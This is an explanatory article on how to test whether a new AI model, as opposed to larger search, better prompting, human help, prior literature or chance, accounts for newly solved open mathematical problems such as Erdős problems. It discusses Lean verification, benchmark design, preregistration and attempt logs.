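# How to test whether a new AI model, rather than search, elicitation or an easy problem, explains a new mathematical result

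## What the claim says and what else could explain the result

In 2026, AI laboratories announced solutions to a series of open mathematical problems, which are precisely stated questions with no published correct answer. These announcements usually name a new model, meaning one particular trained system such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Showing that the proof is correct and showing that the new model explains the success require different evidence, but readers tend to take the solved problem as a measure of how much the new model improves on the previous one.

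OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, dated 1 August 2026, is a good first example. It presents ten results by an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. OpenAI says the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The results range from limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space to a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups and their von Neumann algebras. Each argument came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

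A reader can take two claims from this. The existence claim is that some AI system produced a correct solution to a given open problem. The attribution claim is that the newer model solved the problem because it is more capable than earlier models. A checked proof settles the existence claim but has almost no bearing on attribution, since the proof would be just as valid if an older model or a person had found it. OpenAI did not explicitly make the attribution claim, but readers could easily infer it from an announcement built around the company's next major model. *About FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the AI results of this period as an "existence proof" and observes that it remains hard to tell how common such successes are among problems of real interest.

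The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, is the clearest example of how a proof can be verified without showing that a new model was needed to find it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They named no AI model, since they didn't need to know which one was used to check the proof. Alpöge had worked with Claude, but his announcement did not specify the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A later report, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),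 mentions an internal version. The certificate established within a day that a proof exists, but outsiders could not judge from it whether Alpöge would also have succeeded with last year's Claude.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, someone first writes the conjecture as code, using definitions from Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics. The proof's author then supplies more code, which Lean translates into a long chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel checks the chain and rejects it if any link fails.

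Lean's kernel has had bugs. To guard against such bugs, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

A proof that passes Lean's kernel can still start from the wrong assumptions or prove the wrong theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, therefore imposes two further conditions. First, a proof may use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. This rules out proofs with gaps filled by the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom. Second, the theorem proved must be identical to a trusted copy of the conjecture, including every definition it depends on. Otherwise a submitter could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

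No kernel can check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, or whether the code covers the result in the headline. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes that post as saying that for around 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that any Lean code verified the main theorem would have accepted some existence claims that nobody had yet checked by machine.

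### The Erdős problems and a few working terms

Much of the evidence on AI and open problems comes from questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands, mainly in number theory and combinatorics, and often offered a cash prize for a solution. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, where he marks each as open or solved and visitors discuss them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the tally in the summer of 2026 as 565 solved and 652 open. The list suits AI laboratories because it is public, long and concentrated in areas where language models do comparatively well. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some of the problems, while almost nobody had thought about others since Erdős wrote them down.

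An attempt is one run of one model on one problem, from the first prompt to a solution or a stated limit. That limit is the budget, which can be set in money, working time or tokens, the fragments of text that laboratories count to charge for a model's work. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory, helper agents and a loop to work in. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, for instance, an attempt ended at $300 or 72 hours, and the scaffold supplied Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of papers. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes no published text. Elicitation is everything people do to draw out a model's ability, including prompts, tools, retries and their own guidance. A baseline model is an earlier or rival model run on the same problems for comparison.

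### Seven rival explanations

Suppose a new model correctly proves a result, and there is no record of an earlier model proving it. Greater ability would explain this, but so would each of the following, and several may apply at once.

The laboratory may simply have tried more problems. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported new solutions to four Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had run its Gemini model on 700 conjectures to get them, which is a solve rate of about 0.6%. An equally able model given only 20 conjectures of the same kind would have had about an 11% chance of solving at least one. Someone who heard only of successes would then probably conclude that only the first model had a talent for research mathematics.

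More attempts or more compute on each problem can have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system, produced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for some 50 years, in just under an hour. It used 64 subagents in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so that hour may represent up to 64 hours of work. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg gave a related explanation for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude Fable in July 2026. He is quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* as finding the result unsurprising, because there are a great many polynomials, and checking them is hard for people but easy for machines. This may well undersell what the model did, but it can be tested. If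 search alone was enough, an older model with the same budget should have a fair chance of finding the counterexample too.

Better elicitation can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model. In December 2025, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, ran batches of Erdős problems through GPT-5.2. They noticed that it made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts as if the problem were easier than it was. If an old model got a plain prompt and a new model got a prompt like theirs, the comparison would measure the effect of the prompt as well as the difference between the models.

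Human help is the part of elicitation that is hardest to reproduce. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work on the Riemann Hypothesis towards a promising approach. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. These statements don't show how much an earlier model would have achieved once an expert had pointed it in the right direction.

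The solution may also already be in the literature. At Christmas 2025 Barreto posted what he took to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem, number 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Researchers speak of contamination when a solution, or most of one, is in a model's training data or in sources it can read. Partial cases are more common and harder to judge. The Decoder reports that Bloom traced the core ideas of the Cycle Double Cover proof to a 1983 paper and criticised OpenAI for not citing it. The proof was still new, and much human research applies known techniques to open questions. Attribution is difficult because a newer model may have a later training cutoff or better search tools, and may succeed because it had access to more of the literature.

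Some problems were open mainly because few people had worked on them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. They name exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which was famous in its field. The first competent model tried on an obscure problem may solve it, and which model gets the credit then depends largely on when someone first tried the problem.

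The last alternative explanation is chance. When Adamczewski and Bloom repeated their experiments, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a question from 1962 about the trees that a graph must contain, in one attempt out of three. Three attempts, made under varying conditions, are far too few to establish a success rate, but suppose the rate was one in three for both a new model and an old one. If each made a single attempt, the probability that the new model would succeed and the old one fail would be 1/3 × 2/3, or about 22%. The new model would then appear to have gained an ability that the old one lacked, even though the two were equally good.

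### What laboratories usually leave undisclosed

Outsiders could weigh most of these explanations if laboratories published the relevant facts, but laboratories often do not. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, complains that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. He sees a severe reporting bias toward successes, since failures do not reach the public. He lists four variables that often go undisclosed: the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, the compute, and the extent to which earlier literature had contaminated the problem.

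Tao also offers a template for claims about AI capability, in which some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some tasks with some rate of success. He points out that every "some" is a free parameter, and that different settings give different conjectures. An attribution claim that compares two models must therefore specify the same expense, supervision and tasks for both, or it compares two different conjectures.

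Adamczewski and Bloom group Tao's complaints under four headings (reporting bias, costs, human scaffolding and contamination) and add a fifth gap, the lack of comparison across models. They argue that because nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, nobody knows when AI models first became able to prove these results. This gap affects attribution most directly, because a laboratory could disclose every attempt, dollar and prompt behind a new model's proof without showing how other models do on the same problem.

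OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 shows how far a fairly informative example goes:

| What a reader needs to know | What OpenAI gave in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | Ten successes, described as "a selection"; no total |
| Attempts and compute | Roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions; no number of attempts |
| Human help | The system generated the arguments, and people helped with manuscripts and Lean proofs; no prompts |
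| Prior literature | No progress on the main result for at least a decade; no account of partial results |
| Earlier models on the same problems | Nothing |

The cost figure is ambiguous and doesn't show the total search effort. OpenAI's wording suggests about $2,000 for all ten solutions together, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 for each, a difference of a factor of ten. Willison also noted that there was no information on how many other problems the same amount had been spent on without finding a solution. The search effort, meaning the total spent on all problems, attempts and people, including failures, could be many times larger than either figure.

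### The comparison that the controls approximate

Attributing a result to a new model is a counterfactual claim that a different model, given the same problem, budget and help, would not have found the solution, or would have been much less likely to find it.

Write P(m, b, h) for the probability that model m solves a given problem with budget b and help h, where h includes the prompts, the scaffold and any human guidance. The new model ran with b₁ and h₁. Earlier models, if anybody tried them at all, typically ran with something less, b₀ and h₀. The gap that the public sees then splits into two parts:

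P(new, b₁, h₁) − P(old, b₀, h₀) = [P(new, b₁, h₁) − P(old, b₁, h₁)] + [P(old, b₁, h₁) − P(old, b₀, h₀)]

The attribution claim concerns only the first bracket. The second is what the old model would have gained from the new model's budget and help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model solves a problem 60% of the time, the old one solved it 5% of the time under its original conditions, and the old one would solve it 45% of the time under the new conditions. The model then accounts for 15 points of the 55-point improvement, and search and elicitation account for 40. If the problem was easy or neglected, P(old, b₁, h₁) is high, but nobody had noticed because nobody had tried the old model under those conditions. Chance and the selection of successes don't change the probabilities, but they make a single published solution a poor guide to them.

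Hobbyists and students spent months trying publicly available models on the problems in Bloom's list, and their attempts provide an informal baseline. If a new model solves a problem that they left unsolved, that is some evidence that the model made the difference, especially if the problem is well known and many people are likely to have tried it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many serious attempts the older models made, and with what budgets and prompts, but people had little reason to record the attempts that failed.

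No comparison can hold everything but the model exactly fixed. A newer model often has a later training cutoff, so its knowledge of the literature changes along with its ability. A scaffold tuned for one model may handicap another. An equal budget could mean equal dollars or equal tokens, and whoever runs the comparison has to choose between them. GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same number of dollars buys about half as many tokens.

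## Choosing the problems and recording every attempt

A longer list of problems can by itself make a model look stronger, so testers comparing two models need to fix the list before the run and then record every attempt. Research teams have chosen their problems in very different ways, so the same solve rate often means quite different things on different lists.

### How a long list produces successes

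If a model solves each problem with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of solving at least one of n problems is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with p = 1% has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of solving at least one of 20 problems. Over 650 problems, roughly the number open on Bloom's site in the summer of 2026, that chance is over 99%, and the model will solve six or seven on average.

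Now suppose one laboratory tries its model on 650 problems while a rival tries an equally good model on 20. About 82% of the time, the first laboratory will have at least one solution to announce and the second will have none. To match the first laboratory's chance of having a solution to announce, the rival would need a model that solves each of its 20 problems with probability 28%. Readers who don't know how many problems each laboratory tried could easily conclude that the first laboratory's model is a generation ahead.

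Real problems differ in difficulty, which slightly strengthens the effect. If a model has a 20% chance on one of 20 problems and no chance on the others, its average is 1%, but its chance of at least one success is 20%, compared with 18% if it had a 1% chance on each. Related problems weaken the effect, because ten conjectures that depend on the same missing idea behave more like one conjecture. But the problems would have to be very closely related to cancel out the advantage of 650 problems over 20.

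### What to settle before the run

Advance registration means recording the list of problems, the budget, the stopping rule and the definition of success before the first attempt, in a place where the testers can't change them unnoticed. A laboratory that wants to hide its list from competitors can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone changes the file.

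The list should give the exact statement of each problem and the date when someone last checked that it was open. "The open Erdős problems" is not precise enough, because the set changes. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025. By August 2026 it listed 652 of 1,217 as open, because people had solved old problems and added new ones.

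The stopping rule covers when to give up on a problem and when to end the whole run. Ending the run at the first success inflates the solve rate. Suppose a laboratory takes the 1% model through a list in random order, stops as soon as it solves something, and reports one success divided by the number of problems tried. Over many such runs, the reported rates would average about 4.7%, nearly five times the true figure. If the laboratory always worked to the end of a list of fixed length, the average would be 1%.

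The definition of success has to say who judges the answers and what they will accept. A model may disprove a conjecture instead of proving it, settle one part of a three-part question, prove a weaker variant, or find the answer in a forgotten paper. Each of these could reasonably count as success, but testers who decide after seeing the answers will tend to choose the definition that suits their results.

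### What the attempt log must hold

The attempt log is the record of every attempt, successful or not. A useful one has at least these entries:

| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Problem and exact version of the statement | A corrected statement may be easier or harder than the original |
| Model, version and settings | "The new model" may cover several successive versions |
| Prompts, tools and every human message | Help from people can explain a success |
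| Working time, tokens and cost | Readers can add up the search effort |
| How the attempt ended | Giving up, running out of budget and crashing are different outcomes |
| Who judged the answer, and the verdict | Judges may disagree or change their minds |
| The full output | Outsiders can grade it again |

If an employee stops an attempt because it seems unlikely to succeed, the testers should count it as a failure, though such attempts are easy to leave out. It is less clear how to count crashes. Random server failures don't bias the solve rate, but longer attempts have more time to crash, and models probably take longer on hard problems. The testers should therefore log each crash and decide in advance whether to repeat the attempt.

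Trials by staff matter for the same reason. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was open to anyone, and participants ran their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had used human judgment to select the best of a few attempts, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Readers need to know how many attempts OpenAI made on each of those problems and what the rejected answers contained.

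Laboratories can also try problems on unfinished versions of a model during training. Suppose ten employees each try 20 different problems on three such versions, making 600 attempts before the official test begins. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If someone then adds the solved problem to the official list, the finished model will start with a success that the laboratory found by search. An early version's success would also be evidence about when the ability first appeared, so it is worth logging under that version's name.

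The log should also record changes to the problem list, since lists change even when testers are careful. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, is a good model. Its maintainers removed one problem and recorded why after a re-review showed that the literature already contained the answer. They moved four more to a separate set after those problems were resolved in 2026. They took replacements for rejected candidates from a reserve and never reuse an identifier, so nobody can confuse a new problem with the one it replaced.

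### FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 numbered problems, from the 652 that were open on his site. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. At a minimum, a human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. When a problem contained several questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty.

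Adamczewski and Bloom admit that this is a personal judgment and that the list favours topics Bloom likes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single insight could conceivably settle all seven. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one have the same colour. It appears on the list as three conjectures, one for each answer still possible, so a proof of any one would disprove the other two.

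Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of conjectures written in Lean, supplied 50 of the statements. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Every model got one attempt at each conjecture, within the $300 and 72-hour limits.

During an attempt the model had no network access, so it could not look up a recent proof or get help from another system. Its offline library held 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It worked in one isolated environment and submitted its Lean code to another, where a program called Comparator checked the proof.

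Epoch AI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows the value of setting a spending limit in advance. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed one solution from the score because it had cost $405. They point out that this does not fully correct the error. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have paced its work differently with accurate information.

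All models face the same conjectures under the same limits, so a difference in their scores can't come from a longer list or from human help during the run. The design is less good at separating models that are too weak to resolve any of the conjectures. Only one of the first five models resolved any, so the other four tied at zero, though they could differ a great deal in ability.

The Lean requirement makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's resolution of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find such an argument and run out of money while formalizing it.

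Requiring every problem to be unsolved also puts older systems at a disadvantage. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Those problems could not go on the list, so the systems that solved them get no credit. A fairer comparison between generations would use a list drawn up before either model existed, or would put recently solved problems back in for models whose training cutoff came before the solutions.

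### Everything already formalized

Testers can avoid relying on an expert's taste by taking every problem already written in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, did this with all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. In their system, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs, and Lean reports errors after each edit. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs, and the better ones become starting points for further work. The search on each statement ended with a complete proof or after 3,000 episodes, each a working session by one copy of Gemini.

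The system resolved nine of the 353 statements, or about 2.5%. Because the denominator is known and Lean checked every proof, this result is much more informative than nine separate announcements would have been. But the 353 statements include parts of problems and variants of different strengths, and the nine resolved statements belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom regard only four of those seven as unambiguously resolved.

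The team also amended two statements after the system had found proofs for them. The original versions of problems 125 and 741(i) used "density" in one technical sense. The team changed it to "lower density" in 125 and "upper density" in 741(i), and the system resolved those versions too. Experts checked a statement against Erdős's intention only after the system resolved it, so some of the 344 unresolved statements may contain errors that made them harder than the real problem, or impossible.

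The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only the successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that it omits the full cost of discovery, since they had to run the system on all 353 statements to find out which it could solve. If each failure had cost as much as a success, say $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. The true figure is probably higher, because failed searches continued to the episode limit.

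The team also compared its full system with three simpler ones, but only on the nine statements the full system had already resolved. The simplest version, independent copies of Gemini with feedback from Lean, resolved all nine. This is good evidence that the full system's extra components were not essential for those results. It can't show which system is better over the whole list, because the simplest version wasn't tested on the statements the full one had missed. The same bias arises whenever someone tests an old model only on problems a new model has solved.

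Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their system on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and proved 44 of them (8.9%), a solve rate more than three times as high as on the Erdős statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that Gemini had selected 500 problems for that list from a pool of 2,649, partly because they looked like good candidates for automated proving. This is a reasonable way to find theorems, but it means the 8.9% is a solve rate for conjectures that a model expected to be tractable, and is little guide to the rate on the other 2,149.

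### Everything listed as open

The Google DeepMind run on 700 conjectures, mentioned earlier, covered every problem then marked open on Bloom's site. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they carried it out from 2 to 9 December 2025 with Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. The agent wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, and its own verifier discarded those it judged wrong. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, then reduced what remained to 27 candidates for closer study by experts. The final counts were:

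| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Ambiguous, with no firm verdict | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended (among the 63) | 13 |
| Apparently new (among the 13) | 4 |

Success has to be defined first, because someone could truthfully report very different solve rates from this table. The agent was technically correct in 31.5% of the 200 answers with a firm verdict, solved the intended problem in 6.5% of them, and produced an apparently new result on 0.6% of the 700 problems.

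Even 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which the agent proves open conjectures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include both new proofs and solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The count may also be too low, because the team did not evaluate the 488 answers the verifier rejected, some of which could have been right.

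The team counted nine new results before its final investigation. That number then fell because the team found earlier work in the literature, not because it found mathematical errors. If the team had announced its results a few weeks earlier, it could have claimed twice as many discoveries from the same run.

One of the four, problem 1051, also involved a second attempt. Four of five mathematicians accepted the original answer, but the fifth thought an important step lacked rigour. The mathematicians could not agree, so Feng and colleagues used an answer from a later run, which they had made only on problems already counted as successes. They disclosed this and kept both answers in the published record. Otherwise, readers would have assumed that the published proof came from a single attempt.

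The four new results from 700 problems can't be reliably compared with the nine from 353 statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported in May 2026. Both systems used Gemini, but they had different tools and budgets. One team counted problems and asked for prose, while the other counted statements and asked for Lean. The rate appears to have risen more than fourfold in half a year, which could be a real increase or a result of these differences.

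A catalogue of famous problems is also a poor sample of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws its list from conjectures in recent preprints, most of them uploaded after 2 February 2026. A small language model labelled 3,030 of them as open. The researchers removed 769 because the papers were not primarily about mathematics, and a stronger model then rejected another 337, which left 1,924. The stronger model rejected about 15% of the conjectures it examined, so a tester who relied on the first label would have included many false problems in the denominator. A random sample from such a list, unlike a list of someone's favourites, can support a claim about recent conjectures in general.

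### Problems with unpublished solutions

When a model fails on an open problem, nobody knows whether the model was weak or the problem was close to impossible. First Proof avoids this by using problems that already have short human proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked mathematicians for results with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Before the test, contributors had to register a statement about the novelty and difficulty of their argument. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no data.

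For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. In the first batch, it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work came from the AI and how much from the mathematicians guiding it, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The organisers accepted four systems for the second batch: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds that academic teams had built around publicly available models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further human input. The organisers set no limit on tokens but required a complete log.

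Thirty expert referees then graded the answers, with two or three referees for each answer. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that referees didn't know which system had written each answer. The people who ran the tests didn't know either, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident enough that a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

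There were 39 answers to grade instead of 40, because one system had a technical fault on one problem. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. Combined figures like this can overstate what any single system can do. If four systems each had an independent 30% chance on every problem, at least one would solve about 76% of the list on average. Here the best system was close to the combined total. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that it got six or seven problems basically right.

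The contributors' statements make failures easier to interpret. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that his geometry problem took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random differential equations took three mathematicians together four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. The time a person needed was evidently a poor guide to how hard a problem would be for these systems.

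First Proof's preliminary screening can mislead anyone comparing generations of models. In April 2026 the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers discarded two problems because the models' answers showed that the solutions followed quickly from existing results. None of the screened models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

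Whoever wants a baseline has to run the screened model again, under the same conditions as the new one. Its failures in the screening don't count as a baseline of zero out of ten, because they decided which problems were kept. Suppose two equally able models each solve 30% of problems, with luck deciding which ones. If the organisers keep only the problems the first model failed and count the screening as its result, it will score 0% while the second scores 30%.

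First Proof can show that a system produces correct research-level proofs without help on problems known to have short solutions, but not that it would succeed where mathematicians have failed. Its ten problems are also too few to detect a modest difference between models. Later tests can't simply reuse the list, because the organisers published all the solutions on 10 June 2026 and a model with a later training cutoff may have seen them. Adamczewski and Bloom add that experts have to repeat the laborious grading for each new system. A laboratory that wants to compare a current model with its successor would do better to keep a set of such problems private until it has tested both.

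### When nobody fixed the list

Many results come from people who were trying things without a list of problems. Sometimes they can reconstruct one from billing records, saved transcripts and messages between colleagues. The list should include problems by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every problem on which anyone at the laboratory spent more than $10 with this model. Records of failures are more likely to be missing than records of successes, so a reconstructed solve rate should be treated as an upper limit. If the records show one solution and 140 problems tried, the model solved at most about 0.7% of the problems it was given.

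A fresh run is often more convincing than a reconstruction of the original search. The tester could take every problem in the same field that was open on the day of the first known attempt, remove the one already solved, and run the model on the rest with a fixed budget. This would estimate how often the model succeeds on problems of that kind, though it wouldn't show how much search went into the original result.

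If neither is possible, the result is a discovery with no known success rate. The report should then give the problem, the model, the cost of the successful attempt and any known human help, and state that the number of other problems tried is unknown. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom made additional attempts on FrontierMath Erdős that varied in budget and setup. They reported the extra solutions for their mathematical interest but left them out of the benchmark score.

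Collections of announced successes need the same treatment. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI claims about open problems, presents its table as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved. Even a hundred discoveries reported without success rates cannot give a solve rate, because the failures are missing. These collections can suggest problems for the next fixed list, as long as nobody credits the new model with the solutions that put those problems on the list.

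## Checking that the problem was open and that the intended problem was solved

Even with a fixed list and a complete log, a problem may be a poor test because someone solved it years ago or because its wording makes it much easier than its author intended. Testers should search the literature before the run, ask specialists, search again once they have a proof, and compare the problem the model solved with the one the author intended.

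### The GPT-5 announcement of October 2025

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that in October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney, of Columbia University, and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, which Bloom's site listed as open. The model found a published solution at the first attempt. On 12 October, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" the problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

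Sawhney and Sellke then ran the same kind of search on every problem the site listed as open. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. Sellke announced that the model had found published solutions to ten problems and significant partial progress on eleven others.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted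 the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post (Sherwood News, *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*).

The searches were impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which OpenAI published a month later, describes several of them. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. The answer to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke settled the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from people on the site. But the ten results in Weil's post were evidence that GPT-5 could find and read papers. To show that even this ability came from the new model, someone would have had to give an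 older model the same search tools and prompts.

### Searching the literature before the run

Bloom started his list partly because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine. On Terence Tao's GitHub wiki page about AI contributions to these problems, an "open" status is described as provisional if nobody has done a thorough literature review. *From Solvers to Research* counts around 80 AI-assisted literature searches in the page's data up to 30 June 2026.

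The ten problems with published solutions were about 1.5% of the 685 then listed as open. Even that small share matters, because new solutions were rarer. In the Aletheia run, Feng and colleagues ended up with only four new solutions from 700 problems.

A search should start from the full mathematical statement, since the problem's number on Bloom's site won't appear in older papers and the solution may use unfamiliar terms. It should also include papers published before the problem was posed. The theorem that settles problem 333 appeared before Erdős asked the question, and Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before anyone posed it.

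Earlier solutions can also appear outside journals. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with the help of another AI system. The problem then turned out to be essentially a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Much of the solution to problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post.

Testers should record searches that find nothing, with the date, tools and prompts. Bloom, Tao and others began posting such results on the Erdős site after the October episode. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls them a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The certificate is soft because a search can easily miss a remark like the one that settles problem 1043.

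### Asking specialists

Specialists know about results that no literature search will find, including unpublished proofs and facts that nobody thought worth writing down. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found even the apparently new solutions, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems. Part of the drop in their count of new results came after they privately showed the solutions to outside experts.

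It helps to ask a specialist both whether anyone has solved the problem and whether the written statement is the one people in the field care about. Testers can do this before the run for a list of 20 problems, but it is impractical for 700, so they will probably consult specialists only about the successes. The failures then go unchecked, so the report should describe the denominator of the success rate as "problems listed as open" rather than "open problems".

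### Searching again with the proof in hand

A problem that a model has solved is more likely to have an earlier solution than a random problem on the same list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the problems on a list already have solutions, and that a search finds 80% of those solutions. If the search finds nothing for a particular problem, the chance that an earlier solution exists is still about 1%. If a model then solves that problem, and it succeeds on 20% of problems that already have solutions but only 0.5% of those that don't, the chance rises to about 30%.

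The finished proof also makes the second search easier, because its lemmas and citations show where in the literature to look. In its reasoning on problem 1089, Aletheia repeatedly mentioned a paper by three authors on sets of points with few distances. Feng and colleagues eventually found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by two of the same authors, who seemed unaware that they had answered a question of Erdős. Aletheia never referred to the 1981 paper in its reasoning, but Feng and colleagues think the model very likely absorbed the result in training, and they call this "subconscious plagiarism".

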